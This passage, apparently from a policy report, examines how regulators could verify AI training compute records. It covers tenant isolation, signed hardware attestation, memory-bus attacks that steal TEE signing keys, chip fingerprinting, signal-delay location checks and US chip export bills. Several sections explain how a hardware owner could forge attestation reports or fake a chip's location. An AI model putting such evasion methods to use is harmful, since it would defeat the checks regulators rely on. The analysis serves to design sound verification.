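The most precise FPGA attacks do not carry over to GPUs. Stojilović and colleagues attribute the electrical attacks to FPGA users' control over individual bits and wires, which GPU tenants lack.

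Tenants in the same building still share power. The accelerators in a training run start and stop calculating together, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with them. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that these swings cause batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out early. One tenant's training run could therefore interrupt another's work, even if they share no server or switch.

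A tenant might also do this on purpose. The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) describes research in which a customer strains the electricity grid using only a rented GPU and a suitable workload, although the largest effects come from a simulation. A power-hungry circuit on an FPGA can crash one board, but a large GPU cluster draws far more power, so the provider has to protect equipment throughout the building.

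Power use also reveals information at this scale. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that training on very large clusters causes repeated power fluctuations across a whole facility, while inference does not. A leak like this is a weakness on a shared FPGA, but it could help a verifier because the fluctuations can be measured outside the server, where the tenant's software cannot edit the reading. The fluctuations would suggest that a large training run was under way, but would not by themselves give the number of operations.

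FPGA research also shows that the hardware meant to separate tenants can leak information between them. A component called the IOMMU limits each GPU, FPGA or network card to the memory of the virtual machine it belongs to. Weissman shows that devices share a small cache inside the IOMMU, so one device can detect another's activity by timing its own memory requests. The experiments picked up signs of web browsing and of a database running on a GPU. If one customer has all the devices in the server, the leak does not reach anyone else.

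What one customer leaves on a server remains a concern for the next, though a different one than on FPGAs. A developer that keeps a cluster for months rarely gives up its servers, and when it does, the provider has to clear the GPUs' memory and any local disks. On bare metal, the provider also has to check the firmware, the built-in software that controls the server's components, because the previous tenant had direct access to the machine. Altered firmware could survive a normal wipe and report false readings during the next rental. Wilson says AWS's security chip protects against unauthorized changes to firmware.

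Some AI data centres use FPGAs, but the provider controls them. Microsoft places them between servers and the network in its Azure data centres to process incoming and outgoing traffic. Stojilović and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Microsoft had thousands of these FPGAs and also used them for its Bing search engine and for inference. Customers do not load circuits onto FPGAs in this role, so the attacks by malicious tenants do not apply in the same way.

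A device in this position could also help the provider keep a compute record. It can count the data entering and leaving a server without relying on the tenant's software, and so could a Nitro Card. But the accelerators in a training cluster often exchange data over a separate high-speed network, and a device on the ordinary connection would not count that traffic. To use traffic as evidence of training, the provider would also have to collect data from the separate network's switches.

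### Virtual machines, bare metal and self-owned clusters

The value of isolation to a verifier depends on who controls the software beneath the training job.

| | Virtual machine | Bare metal | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the lowest layer of software on the server? | The provider | Mostly the tenant | The developer |
| 1. The chips served only that tenant | The provider's allocation records support this | The same | There are no tenants to separate |
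| 2. The meter is beyond the tenant's control | Partly | Only for measurements made outside the tenant's software | No |
| 3. Other tenants cannot alter the usage or the record | Supported, unless the hypervisor or management system has a flaw | Supported, unless the network or management system has a flaw | There are no other tenants, but employees could alter the record |

With a virtual machine, the provider can take measurements from a layer the tenant does not control, as long as there is no flaw of the VMScape or container type. This is only partly true for the GPU. A provider usually assigns a whole GPU directly to the virtual machine so that it runs at full speed, and the driver, the program that operates the GPU, then runs in the tenant's own operating system. Because readings from the driver pass through the tenant's software, the provider would need a separate connection to the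 GPU for readings it could fully trust.

On bare metal, a tenant could falsify most readings taken inside the server, because even a monitoring program that the provider installs runs on an operating system that the tenant can change. Rahman and Tajdari's method would therefore need the same hardware safeguards against the tenant that they require against a hardware owner.

The provider of a bare metal cluster still has the rental record, but that gives only an upper limit on the number of operations. The provider can narrow the range with power and network measurements taken outside the server, which are less direct than the GPU's own counters but harder for the tenant to falsify. A regulator that can influence the rental terms may get better evidence by asking for a virtual machine, or for bare metal with a monitoring device that the tenant cannot reprogram.

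Tenant isolation contributes almost nothing if a developer owns its data centre. Assumptions 1 and 3 are easy to satisfy because there are no other customers, but the developer controls the meter, the management system and the logs. It may keep its research teams apart for security, and records of which team used which servers could show how it divided its compute, but the developer also writes those records.

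Heim and colleagues warn that when a developer and its compute provider are essentially the same entity, they may have an incentive to collude, which weakens the provider's role as a check on the developer. They compare this to corporations that run their own banks, and suggest closer supervision, whistleblower protection, or direct inspections by the regulator. A cluster that a cloud company builds and runs for a single developer is an intermediate case, because the provider may measure the developer's compute use but also depend on that developer for its revenue.

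## Signed reports from the hardware

A verifier that suspects both the developer and the provider needs evidence that neither can forge. Some chips can supply it. Each chip signs a report about itself and its software, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. As long as the owner cannot access the key, a valid signature shows that the report came from a genuine device (assumption 4) and that nobody has altered it since the chip signed it (part of assumption 5).

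### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation relies on a private key that the manufacturer puts in each chip at the factory and that stays inside the chip. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate containing the matching public key. Only the private key can produce signatures that match the public key, so anyone with the public key can check whether a signature came from the chip. The private key is the root of trust because every later step depends on it being secret.

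When the machine starts, it *measures* its software, which means each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file completely changes the hash. The list of hashes therefore identifies the software the machine loaded.

The verifier then sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts this number and the hashes into a report, signs it and sends it back. Without the challenge, a dishonest owner could reply with an old report made when the machine was running approved software.

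The verifier checks that the certificate comes from the manufacturer, that the signature matches the certificate, and that the report contains the right challenge. It also compares the hashes with expected values, a step that *FLAIRS* (2023) includes in its definition of remote attestation. A matching hash identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy. Someone still has to review the source code and confirm that building it produces a program with that hash.

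The approved software usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The main TEEs for servers are Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program; Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine; and Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which protects work on the GPU. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that TEEs encrypt data before storing it in memory. The chip makers designed these products for customers who want to check a machine's signed reports before sending the machine confidential data. A regulator would use the same reports to learn what the customer did with the machine.

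### What the reports contain

The table lists the main fields in a report from an AMD processor with SEV-SNP.

| Field | Content | Use in a compute record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | A number unique to the processor | Links the report to one machine |
| Version numbers | The firmware versions on the processor | Lets the verifier reject machines with known flaws |
| Launch measurement | A hash of what the virtual machine contained at the start | Identifies the approved software |
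| Policy | Settings, such as whether the host may debug the virtual machine | Shows whether the protection was fully switched on |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the software in the virtual machine supplies | Holds the challenge, and could hold a hash of a usage figure |
| Signature | Made with a key that belongs to the processor | Shows where the report came from |

None of these fields records the number of operations or the running time. Apart from the challenge, the processor would sign the same report after three months of training as after three months idle.

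GPU reports don't fill this gap. According to MITRE's draft *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (July 2026), the services that check these reports confirm that the GPU is genuine and that its firmware and driver versions are valid. Reports from Nitro Enclaves, AWS's own TEE, do include a timestamp, but it shows only when AWS's system produced the report.

A verifier could request a report from every chip once an hour. For the earlier example of 38,000 H100s running for 90 days, this would produce about 82 million reports, which software could check. The verifier would learn that the chips were switched on at those moments, but not how hard they worked in between.

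To count operations, the verifier would have to approve a metering program and have each machine load it as part of the measured software. The meter would read the GPU's counters and record the number of operations, the number format, the GPU's identity and the period covered. It would put a hash of this entry and the challenge into the report data field, so that the processor's signature covers both. The challenge also helps to date the entry, because the machine must have signed the report after the verifier issued the challenge and before the reply arrived.

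A signature exposes an altered entry but not a missing one, so the meter would have to number its entries and include in each a hash of the previous one, so that a deletion leaves a visible gap. The owner might also restore an earlier copy of the whole log, which would be correctly signed but too short. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021), a design for a TEE on cloud FPGAs, handles a similar problem in memory by keeping counters on the chip, out of the owner's reach. A verifier could also keep the latest entry it has received from each machine and reject any log that does not include it.

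The GPU's driver usually runs in the tenant's operating system, so the verifier would also have to approve the driver and the operating system, unless the meter had its own connection to the GPU. A developer that changes its training software every week might find constant re-approval a burden and would probably prefer a meter that runs separately.

Approval at startup is also not enough for a run that lasts months, because the software may change after launch. MITRE's draft distinguishes evidence about what a machine loaded from evidence about what it does while running. No provider or chip maker currently operates a service that supplies the second kind, so the customer has to add components inside the TEE to produce it.

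In April 2025, metering of this kind was still a research goal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of operations used to train a model as an early target for work on existing TEEs. In its guide, RAND includes AICert, a tool for tracing how a model was trained, but notes that it was still under development in August 2025 and warns against using it in production.

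### Roots of trust held by the provider or the chip maker

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the party that holds the root of trust and the party that checks the signature. A draft from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, sorts attestation services by who fills these two roles. The draft covers services from companies such as AWS, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle, but does not assign individual products to categories.

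A provider can check the chip's raw report itself against the chip maker's certificates and security notices, then issue a *token*, a short signed statement that the report was valid. This saves customers from having to follow every security update. But the verifier receives only the provider's signature, and could not tell if the provider had issued a token without a valid report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, objects to cloud attestation in general for this reason. It argues that the customer ends up trusting an opaque service instead of the hardware.

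AWS owns the root of trust for Nitro Enclaves. It designed the hardware that produces the reports and issues the certificates that customers use to check them. This matters little to a customer that already trusts AWS, but a regulator that wants to check AWS's own records would be relying on AWS at every step.

For GPUs, the chip maker can operate the checking service. The service's token includes a random number that also appears in the processor's report, which shows that the token and the report belong to the same session. The chip maker is less directly involved in any one training run than the cloud provider, but it sells chips to the developers whose compute the verifier wants to count.

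A verifier depends on the fewest parties if it receives the raw report and checks it against the chip maker's certificates itself. MITRE describes this option as still developing on managed cloud services. For GPUs, it is on the chip makers' roadmaps but not yet available on those services. A verifier that refused to rely on any company's checking service would therefore get no usable evidence from the GPUs there, and GPUs do nearly all the computation in training.

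| Who checks the chip's report? | What the verifier receives | What the verifier must believe |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | A token signed by the provider | The provider reports the results honestly, and the chip's key is still secret |
| The verifier, using the provider's certificates | A report signed by the provider's own hardware | The provider built honest hardware and does not sign false reports |
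| The chip maker | A token signed by the chip maker | The chip maker reports the results honestly, and the chip's key is still secret |
| The verifier, using the chip maker's certificates | The raw report | The chip maker gave keys only to genuine chips, and the key is still secret |

A company with its own data centre can also produce raw reports, because the keys come from the chip maker, not a cloud provider. This is an advantage over tenant isolation.

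Signed reports still depend on the chip maker being honest. It could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, and a government might be able to force it to do so. A regulator in the chip maker's own country may accept that risk, but a treaty body whose members include rival states might not, especially if most of the chip makers are subject to one member's laws.

### Keys in rented FPGAs

On cloud FPGAs, even getting a suitable key into the chip is difficult. Intel and Xilinx FPGAs have secure storage for an AES key and the hash of a public key. Zhao and colleagues explain that both manufacturers expected a single developer to load these in a secure place before sending the chip out. Neither is suitable for signing reports to strangers, because anyone who could check a report with the AES key could also forge one, and a public key can only check signatures, not produce them.

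Zeitouni and colleagues point out that a tenant has no secure way to program a private key into a rented FPGA, because the tenant never has physical access to it. Several tenants may also use the same chip within a short time, so a key that one installed permanently would be useless or even dangerous to the next.

Eguro and Venkatesan's 2012 paper, *FPGAs for Trusted Cloud Computing*, introduced the scheme mentioned earlier, in which a trusted authority puts a secret key into each FPGA before the provider installs it. They wanted to protect data such as health records from outside attackers and an untrusted system administrator. Customers can have the authority encrypt their design, or encrypt it themselves with a public key that the authority generates for each chip.

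Zeitouni and colleagues object that this only moves trust from the provider to the authority. The objection is strong for tenants, who may have no more reason to trust the authority than the provider. A verifier is in a better position because it could help choose the authority or take on the role itself. If it took on the role, tenants would have to trust it with the keys, and it would also see any designs they sent it for encryption.

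In ShEF, the manufacturer takes the authority's place. It burns an AES key into each FPGA and uses this key to encrypt firmware that contains a private key. The chip can therefore hold a private key securely without any change to the hardware. At startup, the firmware hashes a small control program, the Security Kernel, and combines the hash with the private key to create a new key pair for signing reports. If someone changes the Security Kernel, both its hash and the signing keys change, so the party checking the report can see that the program is not approved.

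A ShEF report contains the challenge, the hash of the customer's encrypted design, the hash of the Security Kernel, the public signing key, and the firmware's certificate for that key and the Security Kernel. It doesn't include a count of operations either, but the design's hash identifies the circuit that will do the work, so a verifier could require a design with a built-in counter.

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who may control all the software on the host computer, the provider's shell, and the chip itself once it has left the factory. This attacker is close to a dishonest provider. The user still has to trust the manufacturer, the supply chain and the chip's physical package. ShEF does not protect against denial of service, since the provider can always cut the power, so it would not prevent gaps in a compute record. The researchers built a prototype for existing cloud FPGAs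 and measured its performance on Amazon's F1 machines. Manufacturers and cloud providers would both have to cooperate for ShEF to be used in practice.

Later designs also rely on the manufacturer. *TNIC* (2025) describes a trusted network card built on an FPGA, into which the manufacturer burns a unique secret key. The manufacturer, the system's designer and the company that supplies the circuit have to trust one another, but not the cloud provider.

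*Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to clouds with FPGAs from several vendors. Each vendor runs its own authority, which issues keys to its devices. The provider assigns the devices and forwards messages, but holds none of the secret keys. Authenticating a device takes about 4.35 milliseconds, so one computer could authenticate devices 82 million times, once for every chip-hour in the earlier example, in about four days. The design assumes that each vendor protects its master secret and gives keys only to legitimate devices. All of these later designs still need a trusted authority, but they give that role to a company that already has to be trusted to make the chip.

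### Attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that break server TEEs by attaching a small device to the connection between a processor and its memory. TEEs encrypt the data on this connection, but the encryption did not stop attackers who had physical access.

| Attack | Affected products | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Sensitive data; it also let the attacker corrupt protected memory or replay old contents |
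| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access | A key that signs SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | Secret keys, in some cases including those that sign reports |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) attributes the WireTap attack to Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to KU Leuven and Birmingham. It puts the cost of their devices between $50 and $1,000. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros. It also says Intel and AMD had blocked an earlier attack by the same team with a software fix, but the underlying hardware remained exposed.

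TEE.fail, by the team behind WireTap, is the most serious of the three attacks for a compute record. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, whereas the two earlier attacks concerned the third generation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the signing keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. A verifier checking the version numbers in a report from such a machine would have found nothing wrong.

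The attack also affects GPUs, even though the device attaches to the processor's memory. Nvidia's Confidential Computing relies on a TEE on the processor to attest to the system. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that an attacker can use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without any TEE protection, and that the researchers showed how the attack breaks GPU attestation. A verifier could then receive valid reports about a protected environment while the work ran outside it, where an approved meter would not count it.

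Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. It gave a similar answer to researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD does sometimes fix flaws it considers out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it announced firmware updates with release dates in December 2025 for another attack that requires physical access.

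Some sources describe TEEs as more secure than the chip makers' own security documents do. For example, RAND's guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks, like the FPGA survey's description of them as rare, is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but not if the verifier is checking the owner of the machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail requires both physical access and a compromised kernel. An outside attacker would struggle to get both, but a server's owner already has them.

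Attestation is more reliable when the tenant is dishonest than when the hardware's owner is. A developer that rents servers from an honest provider cannot physically access their memory, even if it controls all the software. If the provider is helping the developer, or the two are the same company, the verifier cannot assume that the signing key is secret.

In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* described a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access to the hardware.

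A verifier can limit the damage by registering every machine and accepting each key only for its own machine, so that a stolen key could not be used to attest to a whole cluster. It could also inspect servers for added hardware. But a stolen key still works after the attacker removes that hardware, so inspectors would have to check the servers before the training run and make sure nobody could open them afterwards.

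### Hardware built for verification

Reports from existing TEEs do not include a count of operations, and TEE makers do not promise to keep the keys safe from the owner. In a report for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, Petrie and colleagues propose *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEGs), hardware that would address both weaknesses.

A flexHEG would place an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small computer between the chip and the outside world. The processor could read all the data and instructions going in and out, as well as some of the chip's internal state, and sign statements about them. Its software would be open source, so developers and verifiers could check how it produces those statements.

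The guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their results. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with fewer operations than a set limit, without revealing the exact number. It could also prove that nobody had used a particular set of chips to train a model above the limit. Such a proof would be most useful to a developer whose total compute is above the limit, because rental records could not show that each of its models stayed below it.

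The enclosure is meant to stop attacks like those of 2025. If someone tried to open it, a separate tamper detector would erase the private key and could also permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks even by governments, because they have treaties between rival states in mind. Those states would also have to trust the factories, so they might take apart some finished devices, compare them with the published design, and monitor production.

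FlexHEGs could enforce rules as well as verify claims. For example, a chip might block a large training job that lacks a valid licence. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control over computing could be abused, and suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule. A compute record needs only verification, which would not give anyone the power to switch off a chip.

In April 2025, flexHEGs were still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but thought that strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop. They still listed accurate logging of an accelerator's operations as a research task, along with building an open-source guarantee processor.

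They expected companies that wanted to protect their model weights to pay for part of the development, and US export controls to add to the demand. In January 2025 the US government announced a framework that would have required strict security for some advanced models in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department said in May that it would rescind the framework, so developers of flexHEGs lost one likely source of demand.

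A simpler version could come sooner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a custom network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, while existing TEEs do the rest. TNIC, a step in this direction, describes a network card that can prove its identity and what software it is running. But a network card handles the traffic between chips, not the calculations inside them, so it would have to estimate the number of operations from that traffic or get readings from the GPUs. The verifier might test the estimate by re-running part of the training.

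TEEs were also not yet ready for training at frontier scale. According to Petrie and colleagues, Nvidia's Confidential Computing did not support multi-GPU jobs in early 2025, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Amazon was developing network cards that could encrypt all traffic between servers.

The first versions might have little physical protection beyond locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras. Petrie and colleagues also recommend seals and cameras for accelerators already in use, to make tampering visible. A verifier could add these without waiting for new chips, but inspectors would need regular access to the data centre, and someone other than its owner would have to control the camera recordings.

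## Showing where the computing took place

The sixth assumption behind a compute record is that the devices are at the location it lists. A signed report can show that a chip is genuine without showing where it is. Verifiers need the correct location because inspectors have to know which building to visit, and power or network measurements from outside the servers are useful only if they come from the right site. A treaty might also limit how much training each country does, in which case a cluster secretly moved across a border would count towards the wrong country's total.

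### Region labels

A customer who rents a machine from a cloud provider chooses a region, which is a group of data centres in one area. Amazon's label "us-east-1", for instance, means Northern Virginia. The provider already uses the label in its invoices and scheduling records, so it can add a location to a compute record with almost no extra work. But a region may contain many buildings, and the label is only the provider's claim.

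Contracts give the label some legal force. They often let customers choose the region where the provider stores their data, and a provider that secretly moved the data would risk a lawsuit. But these clauses mainly cover the data, not the chips that process it. Normally only the customer can enforce them, and a developer that wanted to mislead a regulator about the location would have no reason to sue.

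Auditors who certify a provider's security visit some of its data centres and check things such as access controls. They do not normally match accelerator serial numbers to the customers in the provider's records. The provider's logs can link a customer to an individual server, but they are reliable only if the provider cannot alter them unnoticed (assumption 5).

Heim and Egan (2023) proposed in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that the US government ask cloud providers every six months how much computing each region had contracted for. They wanted to spot, for example, a sudden rise in use by companies based in China. The region in such a report is the customer's location, whereas a region label gives the location of the chips. A compute record would need both locations, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another.

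### Recognising the same chip

A verifier that doubts the label could first check whether a tenant's work runs on the chips an inspector saw earlier. Research on cloud FPGAs shows that this is possible without the provider's help. Manufacturing makes each chip slightly different from every other in how fast its circuits are and how quickly its memory cells lose charge, so measuring these properties can provide a fingerprint.

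Amazon's shell stops F1 customers from reading the identifiers built into each FPGA. In 2020, Tian, Xiong and colleagues, in *Fingerprinting Cloud FPGA Infrastructures*, identified the chips anyway, through the memory on their boards. They filled part of the memory with ones, left it without its usual refresh for a fixed time, and recorded which bits had flipped. The pattern differs from one memory module to the next. They compared two recordings with a measure called the Jaccard index:

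similarity = bits that flipped in both recordings ÷ bits that flipped in at least one

The index is close to 1 when two recordings come from the same memory and close to 0 when they come from different memories. If 1,000 bits flipped in each recording and 900 of those bits were the same in both, the index would be 900 ÷ 1,100, or 0.82. Tian and colleagues looked for values above 0.5.

The researchers rented each of three sizes of F1 machine 60 times. The smallest has one FPGA, and its 60 rentals used only 10 different chips. Rentals of the machine with two FPGAs used 6 different pairs of chips, and rentals of the machine with eight used 8 different sets. In total, they rented a chip 660 times and found 86 different ones, for less than $100. No chip appeared in more than one size of machine.

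*PhasePrint* (2025) used a larger sample of 300 FPGAs in four of Amazon's regions. Its method deliberately runs a circuit with slightly wrong timing, so some signals arrive too late and cause errors. The pattern of errors depends on the small delays in each chip. A classifier trained on these patterns identified the chip with more than 99% accuracy, 13 times faster than the best earlier method and at 92% lower cost.

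If an error rate just under 1% carried over to the 38,000 chips in the earlier example, it would produce up to 380 wrong identifications in each round of checks, although repeated measurements could reduce this. This kind of classifier also chooses among the chips it was trained on, whereas a verifier would need it to recognise a substitute that was not one of them.

Amazon has a good reason to hide the identifiers, but a verifier needs them. The attacks through wear and leftover heat work only if the attacker gets a particular chip. *PhasePrint* adds that identification can help honest tenants, because a tenant that recognises its chip can move to another before its data leave a lasting trace.

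The conflict disappears if the provider tells only the verifier where the computing took place. It is also less serious on a dedicated GPU cluster, since other tenants are unlikely to get the same machines.

A fingerprint shows that a chip is the same one as before, but not where it is. If an inspector fingerprints a chip in Virginia and the owner then ships it abroad, the fingerprint stays the same. *PhasePrint* uses "localization" to mean identifying which chip a customer has, and its only evidence of the four regions was Amazon's own labels. Tian and colleagues' fingerprint identifies the memory rather than the chip, so a chip would seem to be a different one if someone replaced its memory modules.

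### Measuring distance by signal delay

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the main ways of locating a chip. The table shows the results.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Signals may be unreliable inside a data centre; equipment costing about $200 can fake them |
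| Nearby transmitters, such as phone masts and wifi routers | 50 to 500 metres | Insecure infrastructure; the chip usually needs an extra antenna |
| Signal delay | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Low precision; someone has to run a network of secure servers |

IAPS preferred signal delay despite its low precision, because it is much harder to fake. A trusted server in a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

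greatest distance = c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time between the challenge and the reply. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the landmark.

Light is slower in optical fibre, travelling at 200,000 kilometres per second according to IETF's *geoAR* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards. The same 10 milliseconds then give a limit of about 1,000 kilometres. The verifier can use this tighter limit only if it is sure that the signal went through ordinary fibre all the way, whereas the 1,500-kilometre limit holds whatever the signal went through.

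Cables rarely run in a straight line, routers take time to pass signals on, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark if the signal travels through fibre, or 150 if it travels through a vacuum. An owner can therefore make a chip seem further away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer, because signals cannot travel faster than light. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be slow.

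*AI Compute Governance*, a LessWrong post, reports delays measured from British Columbia to Microsoft's nearest cloud regions in September 2024. The distance limit calculated from those delays easily reached across the Pacific. The calculation doubled the distance by using the full round-trip time instead of half of it, but slow connections are still a real problem for this method because they loosen the limit.

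*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan that builds on the IAPS report of the same name, describes how several landmarks can narrow the area. The landmarks first time signals between one another. Because the distances between them are known, these measurements can be used to fit a curve that covers about 95% of them and shows how far away a device usually is at each delay. Each landmark then times about 20 replies from the chip and converts the fastest into a distance, which is the radius of a circle around that landmark. The chip should be in the area where all the circles overlap.

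The plan cites a test in Europe that achieved a precision of 100 kilometres with 80 landmarks, and one in the United States that achieved similar precision with 450. The limit set by the speed of light is never wrong, but the curve that gives this precision is less certain, because about one in twenty of the measurements used for calibration falls outside it. The plan therefore recommends comparing readings over hours or days before accusing an owner. IAPS also warns that an owner with a private fibre line, free of the usual congestion, could get replies back faster than the curve assumes and so make a chip seem nearer than it is.

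*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of the method on a current AI server with Nvidia B200 GPUs. Using 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, the researchers placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. They needed no special access to the machine and no key from the manufacturer. But they tested only one server, and presumably nobody was trying to disguise its location.

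A precision of 44 kilometres is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Northern Virginia has dozens of data centres within that distance of one another. A delay check could therefore support a provider's region label, but an inspector would have to confirm the address.

### What the method assumes about the key

A landmark identifies a reply as the chip's by a signature made with the chip's private key. The delay therefore shows where the key is, and the verifier has to assume that the key has never left the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call key extraction the main security issue, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. They could use a copy of the key to reply from an approved country while the chip worked in another.

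The 2025 attacks on server memory make this assumption doubtful when the owner is the suspect. Most GPUs also cannot respond to a landmark directly, so the server's processor has to relay their signed messages. The verifier then needs to know that the processor and the GPU are in the same place. According to the implementation plan, newer products that combine the two are more secure because they limit the distance between them.

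*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying GPUs by hardware fingerprints instead of keys, so there is no stored secret to steal. The verifier would still have to confirm that the fingerprint and the timed reply came from the same GPU. If a GPU took one second to measure its fingerprint and the landmark timed the whole exchange, the timing would show only that the GPU was within about 150,000 kilometres of the landmark, a range that covers the entire Earth.

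Inspectors can avoid the problem of stolen keys by looking at the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately, whereas remote checks would probably need chips that are harder to tamper with. But a government may not want foreign inspectors inside its data centres, and a remote check might reveal nothing more than a chip's general location.

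### Nvidia's software and the American bills

Interest in locating chips comes mainly from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that smuggling was taking place, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

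In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that customers could choose to install to monitor their GPUs, and said the chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. These providers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. At the time, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, enough for two to three clusters of the size in the earlier example. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting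 customers' sites to check that its products were still there.

The software provides better evidence of a chip's identity than of its location. A program on each server sends readings to Nvidia, and the GPU signs a report that Nvidia's attestation service checks every day or on request. For location, Nvidia describes "compute zones", which are groups of servers that the customer has enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. A zone appears to be another label, supplied by the customer, and Nvidia's description does not mention signal delay.

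The signed reports also work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100s in the example. The new requirement does not apply to American cloud companies, so it would not cover many of the clusters that train frontier models. Fleet Intelligence collects readings on power and utilization, which a compute record also needs, but the program runs on a server the owner controls.

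Congress is considering a broader requirement, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and would make companies verify where exported AI chips are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including regular on-site audits and delay measurements from a trusted landmark. A company headquartered in the United States could instead certify that it has continuous and secure control of the chips. Certification might be adequate against smugglers who steal or resell chips, but a verifier that suspects the provider would again have to rely on the provider's own claim.

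wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include the act and two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. All three aim to keep AI chips, or the equipment for making them, from reaching China.

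The Senate was still considering this in November. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on 30 November the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for the defence bill to include such restrictions. The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December.

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that delay measurements combined with physical inspections would be the most robust and feasible approach. It expected them to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warned that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A compute record must meet a higher standard, because a verifier needs positive evidence of where all the chips in a training run were, while investigators can use a suspicious reading as a reason to visit a site.

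CSET also recommended that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, which sells the chips, currently runs Fleet Intelligence itself.

### Objections from industry and China

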